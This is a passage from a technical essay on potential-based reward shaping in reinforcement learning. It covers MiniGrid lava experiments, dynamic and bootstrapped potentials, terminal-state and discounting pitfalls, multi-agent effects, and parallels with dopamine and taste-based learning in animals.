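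The agents' mistakes offer a better explanation. After the earliest stage of training, unshaped agents on the lava task rarely died. They mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they never got past the line of lava. They needed to find the gap. The shortest-path potential rises along the way to it, while the straight-line potential rises towards the goal even when lava is in the way. On the wall task with the larger view, unshaped agents already did so well that no potential could help much.

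With the smaller view, the straight-line potential worsened learning on the wall task, lowering the average from 0.94 to 0.82 (*p* = 0.002). The shortest-path average was even lower, at 0.65, but those runs varied so much that the difference could be chance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also asked whether shaping would help more when the agent could see less, but found no evidence of this.

### Why stepping into lava paid

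Safe shaping also made the agents die more often while they were learning. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, unshaped agents ended 22.5% of their episodes in lava. The straight-line potential raised this to 53.3%, while the shortest-path potential raised it only to 28.9%. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential raised it from 18.7% to 58.2%, and the shortest-path potential raised it to 43.0%.

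The cause is the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this rule is needed to keep one ending from looking better than another. The potentials here were −1 at the start and rose towards 0 near the goal. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is also 0. An agent halfway to the goal has a potential of −0.5, so stepping into lava gives it a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The best ordinary step towards the goal earns only about 0.12.

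Stepping into lava gives no advantage over a whole episode. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, because their sum depends only on the starting potential. An agent that steps into lava collects the rest of that total at once, while an agent that keeps walking collects it gradually. Only the agent that keeps walking can also get the task reward. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of the task reward, so it first learns that stepping into lava gives a larger immediate reward than walking.

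Wiewiora's result gives another way to see this. Negative potentials act like starting the learner with a negative value estimate for every square on the grid, while the end of the episode is worth 0. Any ending, including death, then looks better than continuing. Experience corrects these estimates, but in this case the learner gets that experience from episodes that end in death.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same problem in a different kind of task, where a robot gets a positive reward for entering any final state, including a bad one. The guarantee rules out the obvious remedy, which is to give bad final states a lower potential than good ones.

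Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of the squares next to the lava by about 0.12. This made no detectable difference to learning, and agents still died in 56.3% of early episodes. This may be because a lower potential makes approaching the lava less attractive but makes the last step into it more rewarding, at about 0.62 instead of 0.5 in the example above. It also discourages the agent from approaching the gap, which has lava next to it.

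The death rate alone is a poor guide to choosing a reward. Agents with the one-sided bonus died in only 7.7% of early episodes, presumably because they were going back and forth instead. In a simulation, early deaths only waste time, but a designer training a physical robot would have to protect it by other means.

### Runs that never learned

On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential failed completely. Their agents moved in loops until time ran out, in both training and tests. The other seven did well, each averaging 0.94 or more, and none of the unshaped runs failed.

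Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the failures came from the small reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. In the failed runs, the agent collected about 2.5 to 2.8 units before discounting in episodes that ran out of time, and about 2.1 in episodes that reached the goal. They tested the idea by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, which turns the small reward into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed, so the reward for standing still can't fully explain the failures. The shift also made the last step into the goal less rewarding, a drawback that Müller and Kudenko predict.

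The cause is unknown. One possibility is that the agent sees too little of the map. For the shaping rewards to cancel out as they do in Wiewiora's proof, the critic has to learn the value of each state minus its potential. The potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, but the agent sees only 25 squares at a time. Two places that look the same to it can have different potentials, so no single estimate is right for both. A learner with a separate table entry for every state doesn't have this problem. Another possibility is that the program rescaled all rewards during training, which also disturbs the cancellation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither possibility.

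Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested only two small tasks and used PPO with its standard settings, which they didn't tune separately for each reward. With ten runs per combination, two or three failures are only weak evidence. They decided to test the shifted potential after seeing the earlier results, and they hadn't planned to compare death rates. The shortest-path potential also gave agents information from a complete map that the agents could never see, so some of its benefit may come from the map rather than the shaping. Giving the distances directly to the critic, without changing the reward, would be one way to find out.

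## Does the guarantee survive when the cue's value is learned or the episode ends?

So far, the designer has chosen the corridor potentials before training and kept them fixed. But a cue such as a clicker gains its value through experience, so a potential that tracks what the cue currently predicts has to change during learning. The 1999 proof doesn't cover potentials that change.

### Reading the potential at the right moment

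Some researchers believed that the potential had to settle before the learner could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The potential can keep changing forever, as long as the shaping reward uses the potential that each state had when the learner arrived there:

*F* = γΦ(*s′*, *t′*) − Φ(*s*, *t*)

Here *t* is the time when the learner arrived in *s*, and *t′* is the time when it arrived in *s′*.

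Suppose Light has a potential of 3 on the learner's first visit and 5 on its second. Start and Food stay at 0, and γ is 0.9 as before.

| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Light | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Light back to Start | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2.7 |
| Start to Light | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Light to Food | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −3.6 |

The total is zero, as it was with a fixed potential, because leaving Light subtracts exactly what arriving added, after discounting. The two amounts might not cancel if the program looked up Light's potential again on leaving. If the potential had dropped from 5 to 3 during the visit, the learner would get 4.5 for arriving and lose only 3 one step later, which discounts to 2.7, for a net gain of 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8.

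Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that carried no useful information. Their learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the learner entered it. In another, the upper limit on the random potential rose with distance from the goal, so the shaping tended to encourage moving away. The learners found the 41-step route in both versions, though they took longer to find it than a learner with no shaping.

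A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of starting estimates, because those can't anticipate later changes. It can also leave some of the learner's estimates out of date. Suppose Light has a potential of 3 while the learner finds out that eating is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and that Start is worth 9. The potential then drops to 0, and the learner tries turning back, which now looks worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This seems better than eating only because the estimate for eating still has the old potential subtracted. If the learner corrects each estimate by the full error, it turns back once more before its estimate for turning back falls to 6.6. It then eats and learns that eating is now worth 10. Devlin and Kudenko point out that for a single learner such effects are temporary under the usual conditions for learning to succeed.

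### Replaying old experience

Many programs store their past moves in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the program made a move, it must choose which shaping reward to use. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against updating the potential of the state the program entered while keeping the old potential of the state it left.

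For example, suppose the buffer contains moves recorded when Light had a potential of 3, and the potential is now 6. If the two versions are mixed, arriving at Light adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, but leaving it subtracts only 3. From Light, eating is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Going back and forth gives −3 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 1.86 per round trip, or about 9.8 after discounting if it goes on forever, so the program would learn never to eat. The mismatch has the same effect as adding a flat bonus of 2.7 to a safe potential, and in this corridor a flat bonus above about 2.11 is harmful.

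The program can stay consistent in two ways. It can store both potentials with each move, which preserves the shaping reward the learner received, or it can recalculate both whenever they change, which gives ordinary potential-based shaping with the current potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the second approach. A model that interprets images and text compares pairs of pictures and judges which is closer to the goal, and a network learns a potential from these judgments. After each update to the network, the program recalculates all the shaping rewards in its buffer.

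With stored potentials, the learner trains on a mixture of rewards from different times. If the potentials are recalculated instead, the reward function changes after every update, although its optimal policies stay the same. The *Unified Framework* review found no controlled study of which problem matters more in practice. Programs that learn only from fresh experience don't have to choose between storing and recalculating potentials, but their rewards still change as they learn.

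### Using the learner's own estimates as the potential

The guarantee is weaker when the potential depends on the learner's current estimates. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, we can include time in the state, and the theorem then applies to policies that depend on time. If the potential depends on the learner's estimates, the state must also include those estimates and perhaps the contents of the replay buffer. According to the same review, a guarantee about this much larger problem doesn't imply one about the original task.

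The estimates determine the shaping rewards, which change the estimates. This feedback loop may also keep the estimates from ever settling, even if the sum along every path cancels perfectly.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, accept this loop in exchange for a potential that needs no knowledge of the task. In place of the unknown optimal values, they use the learner's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η:

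Φ(*s*) = η*V*(*s*)

If the estimates settle, each settles at the true value divided by 1 + η. With η = 1, the corridor learner would estimate 5 for Light instead of 10, and Light's potential would also be 5. Eating would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 and turning back 8.1 − 5 = 3.1, so eating would still be better by 1.9.

Whether the estimates settle depends on how fast they change. Suppose η is 1 and the learner corrects by the full error. The first meal raises its estimate for eating from 0 to 10, which also gives Light a potential of 10. The next meal is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the estimate falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats. If the learner corrects by only half the error, the estimate reaches 5 after the first meal and stays there.

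Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The proof covers a learner that keeps a table of values and corrects each one by the full error.

They tested the method on 40 Atari video games with DQN, a standard program that learns action values with a neural network. They tried six positive values of η and used the best one for each game. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in 5 of those. In 6 games, even the best η lowered the score. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Learning sped up most early in training.

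The gains for individual games are probably somewhat inflated, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose η after seeing the scores, and each score came from only five runs. The best η overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the upper limit in the proof. Larger values did worse, and negative values did worse still, although the proof allows η as low as −1. The theory is therefore little help in choosing η.

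It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from shaping. For a simple algorithm that learns only state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to removing the shaping, dividing all rewards by 1 + η, and making each correction 1 + η times as large. With η = 2, the rewards would be a third of the size and the learning rate three times as high. DQN is more complicated, and the method also changes how it compares actions. But the experiments used the same learning rate for every η, so they don't show whether an unshaped learner with a higher learning rate would have done as well.

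### A tempting place to rest

The telescoping sum for a run of *N* steps leaves two terms:

γᴺΦ(*s*ɴ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The second term is the same for every policy, but the first depends on where the run ends, which the learner can often control. This is why Grześ required the potential to be zero wherever a run ends. Without that rule, the first term can change which behavior is best, even though the reward added at every step has the correct potential-based form.

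Suppose we add a resting place beside Light. Entering it ends the run and gives no task reward, but the designer has given it a potential of 15. Light has a potential of 3 and Food has 0.

| Choice at Light | Task reward only | Resting place has a potential of 15 | Resting place has a potential of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to Food | 10 | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 | 7 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 15 − 3 = 10.5 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 |

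With a potential of 15, resting yields more reward than eating. If the run continued, the learner would lose those 15 units when it left the resting place, but the run ends first. Setting the potential to 0 restores eating's original lead of 10 over resting.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move. This doesn't work, because the same problem can occur one step earlier. If the resting place has a doorstep with a potential of 15, the learner gets 10.5 for stepping onto it and then loses nothing by going inside to rest. If the end instead has a potential of 0 and the last move is shaped as usual, the learner loses 15 by going inside, and the whole detour is worth 10.5 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.

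Setting the potential to zero at every possible ending leaves optimal behavior unchanged, with or without discounting. Without discounting, any other value also works if all endings share it. With discounting, the term left over from shaping also depends on when the episode ends, so a shared positive potential favors finishing early.

The rule also applies when a run stops because time is up. Suppose Light has a potential of 15 and runs stop after three moves. A learner that goes from Start to Light, back to Start and to Light again keeps 0.729 × 15 ≈ 10.9, more than the 9 it would get by eating. The program therefore has to set Light's potential to 0 when a run stops there. Light can keep its usual potential at all other times, since the potential is allowed to change. But the same move then gives different rewards at different times, which may make learning harder if the learner can't observe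 the time.

A learned potential won't necessarily be zero where an episode ends, so the designer has to set it to zero there. The method that learns from pictures does this, and also caps the potential everywhere else at 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1, so the step that reaches it always earns at least 0.1. The zero rule protects only the total reward over a run. In the MiniGrid experiments, it also made stepping into lava look attractive early in training.

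### Leaving out the discount factor

The shaping formula must use the same γ as the learner. The shortcut Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which Jeon and colleagues used for their humanoid robot, is correct only if the learner doesn't discount.

If the corridor learner has a γ of 0.9 and Light has a potential of 3, arriving at Light now gives 3 and leaving costs 3 one step later. A round trip from Start is worth

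3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3

The learner can collect this as often as it likes. Going back and forth forever is worth 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.6 from Start, compared with 9.3 for going to the food, so a potential of 3 does no harm here. But the value of the loop grows with the potential:

| Potential of Light | Going to the food | Going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 21 | 11.1 | 11.05 |
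| 30 | 12.0 | 15.8 |

The loop wins above the threshold of about 21.1 mentioned earlier. In general, if the food gives *R*, this threshold is

Φ(Light) = *R*(1 + γ) / γ

This threshold is slightly more than twice the food reward for any γ close to 1. Raising γ to 0.99 greatly reduces the gain from each round trip, but it also makes the learner discount later rewards less, so the threshold only moves to 20.1. A rough guess at Light's true value of 10 would therefore be safe, which may explain why the shortcut sometimes works. Grześ notes that plain differences aren't safe in general under discounting, so a designer would have to check them for each task.

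If the shaping formula instead uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the learner uses 0.99, a round trip is worth 2.7 − 0.99 × 3 = −0.27. Each visit to Light then slightly reduces the learner's return, which could lead it to choose a worse route that avoids Light.

### When the learner can't see everything

In the MiniGrid experiments, the shaping rewards canceled along a path regardless of what the agent could see. The potential can also use incomplete information. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) suggest defining potentials over the learner's observations instead of the true state, because the same argument then applies.

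Another option is to calculate the potential from the learner's beliefs. If the corridor is foggy and the learner thinks there is a 70% chance that it is at Light, its potential could be 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This number changes as the learner gathers evidence, but the learner always calculates it by the same rule, so the *Unified Framework* review classes the method as ordinary, fixed shaping with beliefs as part of the state. The guarantee covers policies that choose actions based on those beliefs. It doesn't ensure that the beliefs are accurate, and an overconfident learner may get poor guidance.

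The rule about endings causes a problem for planners that look only a limited number of steps ahead. If a planner looks five moves ahead and the food is twenty moves away, none of its plans reaches a reward. Adding shaping but setting the potential of each plan's last state to zero doesn't help, because every plan then gets the same total. To choose between plans, the planner needs the leftover term, which favors those that end closer to the food.

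Eck and colleagues used potentials in this way in 2016, for planning with incomplete information. Grześ explains that their proof that optimal behavior stays the same holds only in the limit, as the planning horizon grows to infinity. With a short horizon, the potential can change the plan. This helps if the potential accurately estimates the reward beyond the horizon, but a bad estimate can make the plan worse.

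### Several learners at once

When several learners share an environment, potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can affect which equilibrium they reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2011 with a two-learner game. The first learner chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both learners choose between two actions and get 10 if their choices match or −10 if they don't. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first learner would do better by playing safe.

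Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times.

| Extra reward | What the learners ended up doing |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favors matching | Matching in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favors a mismatch | Playing safe; never matching |
| Larger reward for a mismatch, not potential-based | Mismatching |

The bad potential kept the learners from reaching the best outcome, though it didn't make them settle on a mismatch. Presumably it led them to try mismatching more often early on, and the first learner learned from the resulting losses to avoid the risk. A single learner with a bad potential can eventually recover by exploring. With two learners, each one's exploration changes what the other experiences, and once both choose the safe action, neither has much reason to change.

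The 2012 experiments included a similar game, in which the safe option was worth 5. Without shaping, the learners matched less than 10% of the time. With random potentials that changed on every visit, they matched more often, even when those potentials favored a mismatch. The potentials contained no useful advice, so the improvement must have come from how they changed the learners' exploration. The same effect may not occur in other games.

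Potentials don't show which learner deserves credit for a shared reward. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine potentials with difference rewards, which measure how much each learner contributed to the group's performance.

The rule about endings also matters here. Grześ considers a version of the 2011 game that ends as soon as the learners reach an outcome. If the mismatch outcome keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium. Without discounting, a potential of 30 would turn the −10 for a mismatch into 20, twice the reward for matching.

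## Could the brain's cue signals be harmless by design?

Adamczyk and colleagues built an extra reward out of the learner's own value estimates. A learner that uses prediction errors already does something similar with no extra reward, as we can see by putting brackets around part of the formula:

δ = *r* + [γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, with the learned value as the potential. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that with this potential, the shaped reward equals the prediction error. If the brain learns from prediction errors, and a cue strengthens behavior only through those errors, then the value added when the animal reaches the cue is subtracted when it leaves.

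### What the cue gives and takes back

The first time the corridor learner pulls the lever that moves it to Light, the prediction error is 9. If the learner then moves on to Food, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If someone has removed the food, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. This error comes one step after the lever pull, so it is discounted to −9 and cancels the original 9.

The boost from the lever also fades when the food is there. Once the learner has raised its estimate for the place with the lever to 9, another pull gives an error of 0 + 9 − 9 = 0. If the learner instead treated the 9 as a reward and subtracted nothing, it would get a flat bonus more than four times the harmful level of about 2.11.

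The cancellation applies to the sum of the errors along a path. A single error can mislead if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the learner wrongly values Start at 20. Turning back from Light then gives an error of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, while eating gives 0. But returning to Light gives 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11. After discounting the second error, the two add up to 8 − 0.9 × 11 = −1.9, which is the true change in value from taking the detour.

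Schulman and colleagues use this to train simulated robots to run. They judge an action by a weighted sum of the errors that follow it, where a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much later errors count. At λ = 0 only the next error counts, so the signal is steady but biased if the values are wrong. At λ = 1 all later errors count in full, which removes this bias but adds a lot of noise.

### Does dopamine report these errors?

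The best-known candidate for a prediction error in the brain is phasic dopamine, the brief rises and falls in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. In monkeys, these neurons fire a burst when a reward comes unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire the burst at the cue instead of at the reward. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, firing drops below its usual rate. This pattern matches the corridor's errors of 9 at the cue, 0 at the food and −10 when the food is missing.

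Researchers have also found neurons that could do the subtracting. Some inhibitory neurons close to the dopamine neurons track how much reward the animal expects, and their activity changes little when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. Experimenters controlled these neurons with light and showed that the neurons subtract from the dopamine response. The subtraction is less complete in mice than in monkeys, and a fully predicted reward usually still produces some dopamine in mice. Bech and colleagues suggest that mice may judge time less precisely or have had less training.

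Other experiments tested whether dopamine can reinforce actions. Mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons learned to poke their noses into a hole or press a lever to switch those neurons on, and some kept pressing even when they also got a foot shock. Mice also avoided reductions in dopamine firing. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* concludes from such manipulations that dopamine errors draw behavior towards better rewards and away from worse ones.

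These experiments show that a burst is enough to reinforce an action, but not that natural bursts cancel out, because the light adds dopamine that no later dip has to offset. In the prediction-error model, the extra dopamine acts like a fixed bonus for pressing the lever.

### A burst without a dip

Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors. In the main rival model, ANCCR, an animal that gets a reward looks back for what might have caused it, instead of predicting forward from each cue.

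Burke and colleagues, whose mice learned from fewer pairings when the rewards were farther apart, also compared when dopamine responses to the cue and dips at a missing reward first appeared. The cue responses appeared after about 25 trials on which the reward was missing, and the dips after about 107. In standard prediction-error models, the two develop together or the dip comes first. ANCCR predicts that the dip comes later, because a missing reward becomes meaningful only after the animal has learned the link between cue and reward. Burke and colleagues say a modified prediction-error model might also fit if the animal learned to expect the reward before learning when to expect it.

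The delay matters for shaping whichever model is right. If dopamine carried the shaping reward, the cue would have produced a bonus for dozens of trials before a missing reward produced any penalty.

A second piece of evidence is dopamine ramps, which are gradual rises in dopamine as an animal nears a reward. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, whether ramps appear depends on the time between trials, not the time between cue and reward. A prediction-error model can reproduce this if its discount factor changes with the time between trials, but there is no obvious reason for the factor to change that way.

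Qian and colleagues found opposing evidence when they weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving extra rewards at other times. This had more effect when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue announced them. A prediction-error model explains this easily, since unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, which leaves a smaller rise in value when the cue appears. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar. Every announced reward would then have strengthened a general link between cues and rewards, protecting the original link.

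Dopamine could also signal an error based on only part of what the animal expects. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes such a case in the dorsolateral striatum, one of the regions that receive dopamine. There, the signal at the outcome fits the reward minus a prediction based only on the stimulus, leaving out anything the animal expects regardless of the stimulus. In the same model, the response to the stimulus also contains only that partial prediction, so the signal at the outcome subtracts roughly what the response to the stimulus added, which matters more for shaping than how accurate the prediction is.

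### Measuring a cue by the time it saves

Psychologists were using differences to explain conditioned reinforcement decades before the shaping theorem. In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed delay-reduction theory, in which a cue reinforces behavior to the extent that it brings food closer in time. In *Optimal and Non-optimal Behavior Across Species*, Fantino gives the example of two cues that each come 10 seconds before food, the first after a 60-second wait and the second after a 20-second wait. The first cue signals that 60 of the 70 seconds are over, an improvement of 86%. The second signals an improvement of 20 seconds out of 30, or 67%, so the first should be the stronger reinforcer.

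A prediction error behaves similarly, because a longer wait means a lower value before the cue and a bigger rise when it comes on. But delay reduction is a proportion, and proportions don't telescope. Suppose we add another cue to the 70-second wait, 35 seconds before the food. It signals a 50% improvement, and the cue 10 seconds before the food now signals an improvement of 25 out of 35, or 71%. The total is 121%, up from 86%, although the food comes no sooner. If we used these percentages as cue rewards, a learner might choose a worse route because it had more signals. We could avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new delays, which is a difference of potentials without discounting.

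Fantino's theory also includes no penalty for leaving a cue. That is reasonable for a theory meant to predict which cue an animal will prefer, but it means we can't tell from the theory alone whether the cue's effect cancels.

Observing-response experiments suggest that cancellation is incomplete. In these experiments, an animal can peck or press to find out whether food is currently available, but this doesn't change how much food it gets. Suppose a rich period is worth 10, a period with no food is worth 0, and the two are equally likely, so the animal's estimate before looking is 5. Ignoring the slight delay, good news gives a prediction error of +5 and bad news gives −5, so looking gains nothing on average. Yet many species, even goldfish, learn to look. Fantino reports that good news reinforces looking and bad news doesn't. If bad news counted as heavily as good news, prediction errors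 alone wouldn't reinforce looking.

Fantino and Wendy Williams also tested whether pigeons follow the cue or the food. After a search period, one option gave a single reward after about 30 seconds, and the other gave two rewards in sequence, each after about 60 seconds. If the search takes 100 seconds, the first option gives one reward every 130 seconds and the second gives two every 220, so the second gives about 18% more food per second. For search times between 61 and 132 seconds, the double reward gave more food, but delay reduction predicted a preference for the single one. The results agreed with delay reduction in all 11 replications.

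Fantino suggests that animals use delay reduction as a rule of thumb that usually leads to the most food. The result doesn't prove that the cues added an uncancelled reward, because an animal that discounts steeply might prefer the single reward only because it comes sooner.

### Sweetness as a loan

Dayan has explicitly proposed that the brain uses potential-based shaping for taste. Animals eat for nutrition, but digestion is so slow that it is hard to connect its benefits with the choice of food. In this account, the pleasure of a taste is an early estimate of how nutritious the food will be. The brain would add this estimate to its prediction error when the animal tastes the food, then cancel it when signals from the gut indicate what the food contained.

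He uses this to explain a distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues draw between "liking" and "wanting". Researchers measure "liking" by an animal's facial reactions to a taste. Opioids change these reactions, but dopamine largely doesn't. "Wanting" is the pull a food exerts on behavior, and it depends heavily on dopamine. In Dayan's account, "liking" supplies the potential, and the gut's report supplies the true reward, which governs "wanting" in the long run. His prediction error is

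δ = *r* + [Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)] + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

The formula has no γ because the simulated animal doesn't discount future rewards. The potential is zero when a trial ends, so the formula meets the theorem's conditions. For an animal that did discount, the formula would need γ. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a wait of ten steps, the formula without γ would offset only about 90% of the pleasure.

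Dayan tested the idea in his simulation, where a morsel of food benefits the animal only after ten steps of digestion. Without shaping, the starting estimate can't change until about the eleventh morsel. The animal finds a morsel on only 30% of trials, so this takes around 37 trials, and the first change is tiny.

With a perfect potential, Φ rises from 0 to 1 when the animal tastes the morsel, stays at 1 during digestion, and returns to 0 as the benefit of 1 arrives. The first morsel therefore produces an error of 1 at the start, and the estimate begins to rise immediately. There are no errors during digestion, so the animal's learned values for those states stay at 0 and the whole forecast comes from the potential. Dayan notes Wiewiora's result that starting the values at Φ would have the same effect, but he keeps the potential separate from the learned values because he wants to model taste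 and learning as separate systems.

He then made the potential imperfect by having it fade steadily from 1 to 0 after the taste, as if the memory of sweetness didn't last until digestion was over. The benefit arrived in five parts. The starting estimate rose quickly, dipped slightly between about trials 200 and 400, and then recovered. It dipped because each drop in the potential produced a small negative error, and these errors spread back to the start before the effect of the digestive benefit did. The learned values eventually compensated exactly for the faults in the potential.

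The last simulation used three flavors, with taste and nutrition set separately.

| Flavor | Potential from taste | Benefit from digestion | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly and ends high |
| Sweet but not nutritious | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays |

The sweet flavor with no nutrition gives +2 on tasting and −2 when digestion yields no nutrients. At first the loss affects only the estimates for the end of digestion, so the flavor seems attractive. With further learning, the loss spreads to earlier estimates until it cancels the gain. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that helps as long as "wanting" repays it on time.

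### What animals do when taste and nutrition disagree

As far as Dayan knew in 2022, nobody had run the three-flavor experiment, so the curves are predictions. The closest evidence comes from flavor–nutrient conditioning. In one method, each time an animal licks a liquid, a tube sends a different liquid directly into its stomach. The experimenter can pair a sweet taste with no nutrients, or an unsweetened taste with nutrients. As Dayan summarizes this work, the mouth and nose quickly determine "liking", while slower signals from the gut determine how much the animal consumes in the long run. This agrees with where his curves end, but it doesn't test the rapid rise and later fall he predicts for the sweet flavor without nutrients.

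Dopamine measurements also partly fit the shaping account. A shaping signal should produce an early response to taste alone. Tellez and colleagues found that sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, triggered as much dopamine release as sugar in the ventral striatum, but not in the dorsal striatum. However, studies disagree about how the gut's signal reaches the dopamine system. Han and colleagues traced it to the dorsal striatum, while Fernandes and colleagues traced much of it to neurons that mainly supply the ventral striatum.

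Dayan lists several facts that fit less well. Fructose can be sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body, yet it seems to produce little "wanting" through the gut. Some procedures can also make animals strongly "want" things they persistently dislike. If experience simply corrected the taste estimate, nutritious foods should come to taste much better, but the change in pleasure is small compared with the change in "wanting".

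The hardest problem is keeping track of the early reward from a cue such as sweetness, so that the brain can subtract it later. The potential has to last until digestion is over, and the brain has to know which food the gut's signals refer to. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often credited the wrong one. The theorem assumes that the state contains everything relevant, including what the animal has eaten. Without that record, the brain can subtract the early reward for a sweet, non-nutritious food from the value of whatever the animal eats next.

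Tastes can also change. An animal that gets sick after eating may come to dislike the food even if the food wasn't the cause. Dayan argues that such changes don't affect the final values if they stop before learning ends. Devlin and Kudenko's proof allows the potential to change throughout learning, as long as leaving a state subtracts the potential that arriving there added. But an animal that now avoids the food may never eat enough of it to learn that it was harmless.

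### When the missing γ does the work

Dayan assumes that nutrition is rewarding. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) try to explain why by updating an older theory in which reward is the reduction of a bodily need. They define drive, *D*, as a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state, for example in temperature or blood sugar. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

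If we set Φ = −*D*, this reward is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), the shaping formula without γ. Omitting γ is essential here. Suppose an animal with a drive of 10 can reach its ideal state either in one step or by first going through a worse state with a drive of 20. The table gives the total reward for each route.

| Reward rule | Straight to the ideal state | Through the worse state |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, no discounting | 10 | −10 + 20 = 10 |
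| Drive reduction, γ = 0.9 | 10 | −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8 |
| Shaping formula, γ = 0.9 | 10 | −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10 |

Only the middle rule gives the animal a reason to avoid the worse state. Keramati and Gutkin prove that under this rule, the total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. The animal therefore gets the most reward by keeping drive as low as possible over time. Without discounting, any suffering along the way would cancel out of the total, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount.

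Leaving out γ added a small constant bonus to the humanoid robot's existing task reward. In drive reduction, the term left over from the missing γ is the entire task reward. If γ were restored and there were no other reward, every behavior would earn the same total, so the animal would have no reason to prefer one over another.

Keramati and Gutkin also use taste as an early estimate, because dopamine neurons respond to food long before digestion. They draw on a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when it came by mouth but not when it went straight into the stomach. The animals still stopped drinking after the same total amount by either route. In the model, reward depends on the taste of water, while drive depends on the water itself. The result doesn't rule out Dayan's view that the gut supplies the true reward, since he too expects learning to be slow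 without a taste, and water may differ from nutrients.

The two models differ more clearly over a sweetener with no calories. Suppose an animal's drive is 10 and each sip tastes as if it will lower the drive by 2. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the sip gives a reward of 2, the drive stays at 10, and the next sip gives 2 again. The animal can repeat this cycle for a positive total reward until it learns that the taste is misleading. This is why their proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable requires accurate taste estimates. In Dayan's model, a later penalty of 2 cancels each sip's reward when no nutrition follows.

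To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, *T*, for very tasty food, regardless of what the animal needs. Their simulated animal then keeps eating past its ideal state. They base the assumption of *T* on findings that opioids and dopamine drugs can make animals and people eat more than they need. Dayan cites other experiments, in which the gut's assessment of food mattered more for overconsumption than its taste did. Offering animals Dayan's sweet but non-nutritive flavor for long enough would help distinguish the two accounts, because the flavor should stay attractive only if the bonus is lasting rather than a loan.

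## Is an animal captured by a cue pursuing extra reward, or just responding?

Flagel and colleagues used a lever to signal food to rats. The lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and when it slid out again, a pellet dropped into a nearby food cup regardless of what the rat did. With training, some rats went straight to the food cup when the lever appeared, while others ran to the lever and chewed it.

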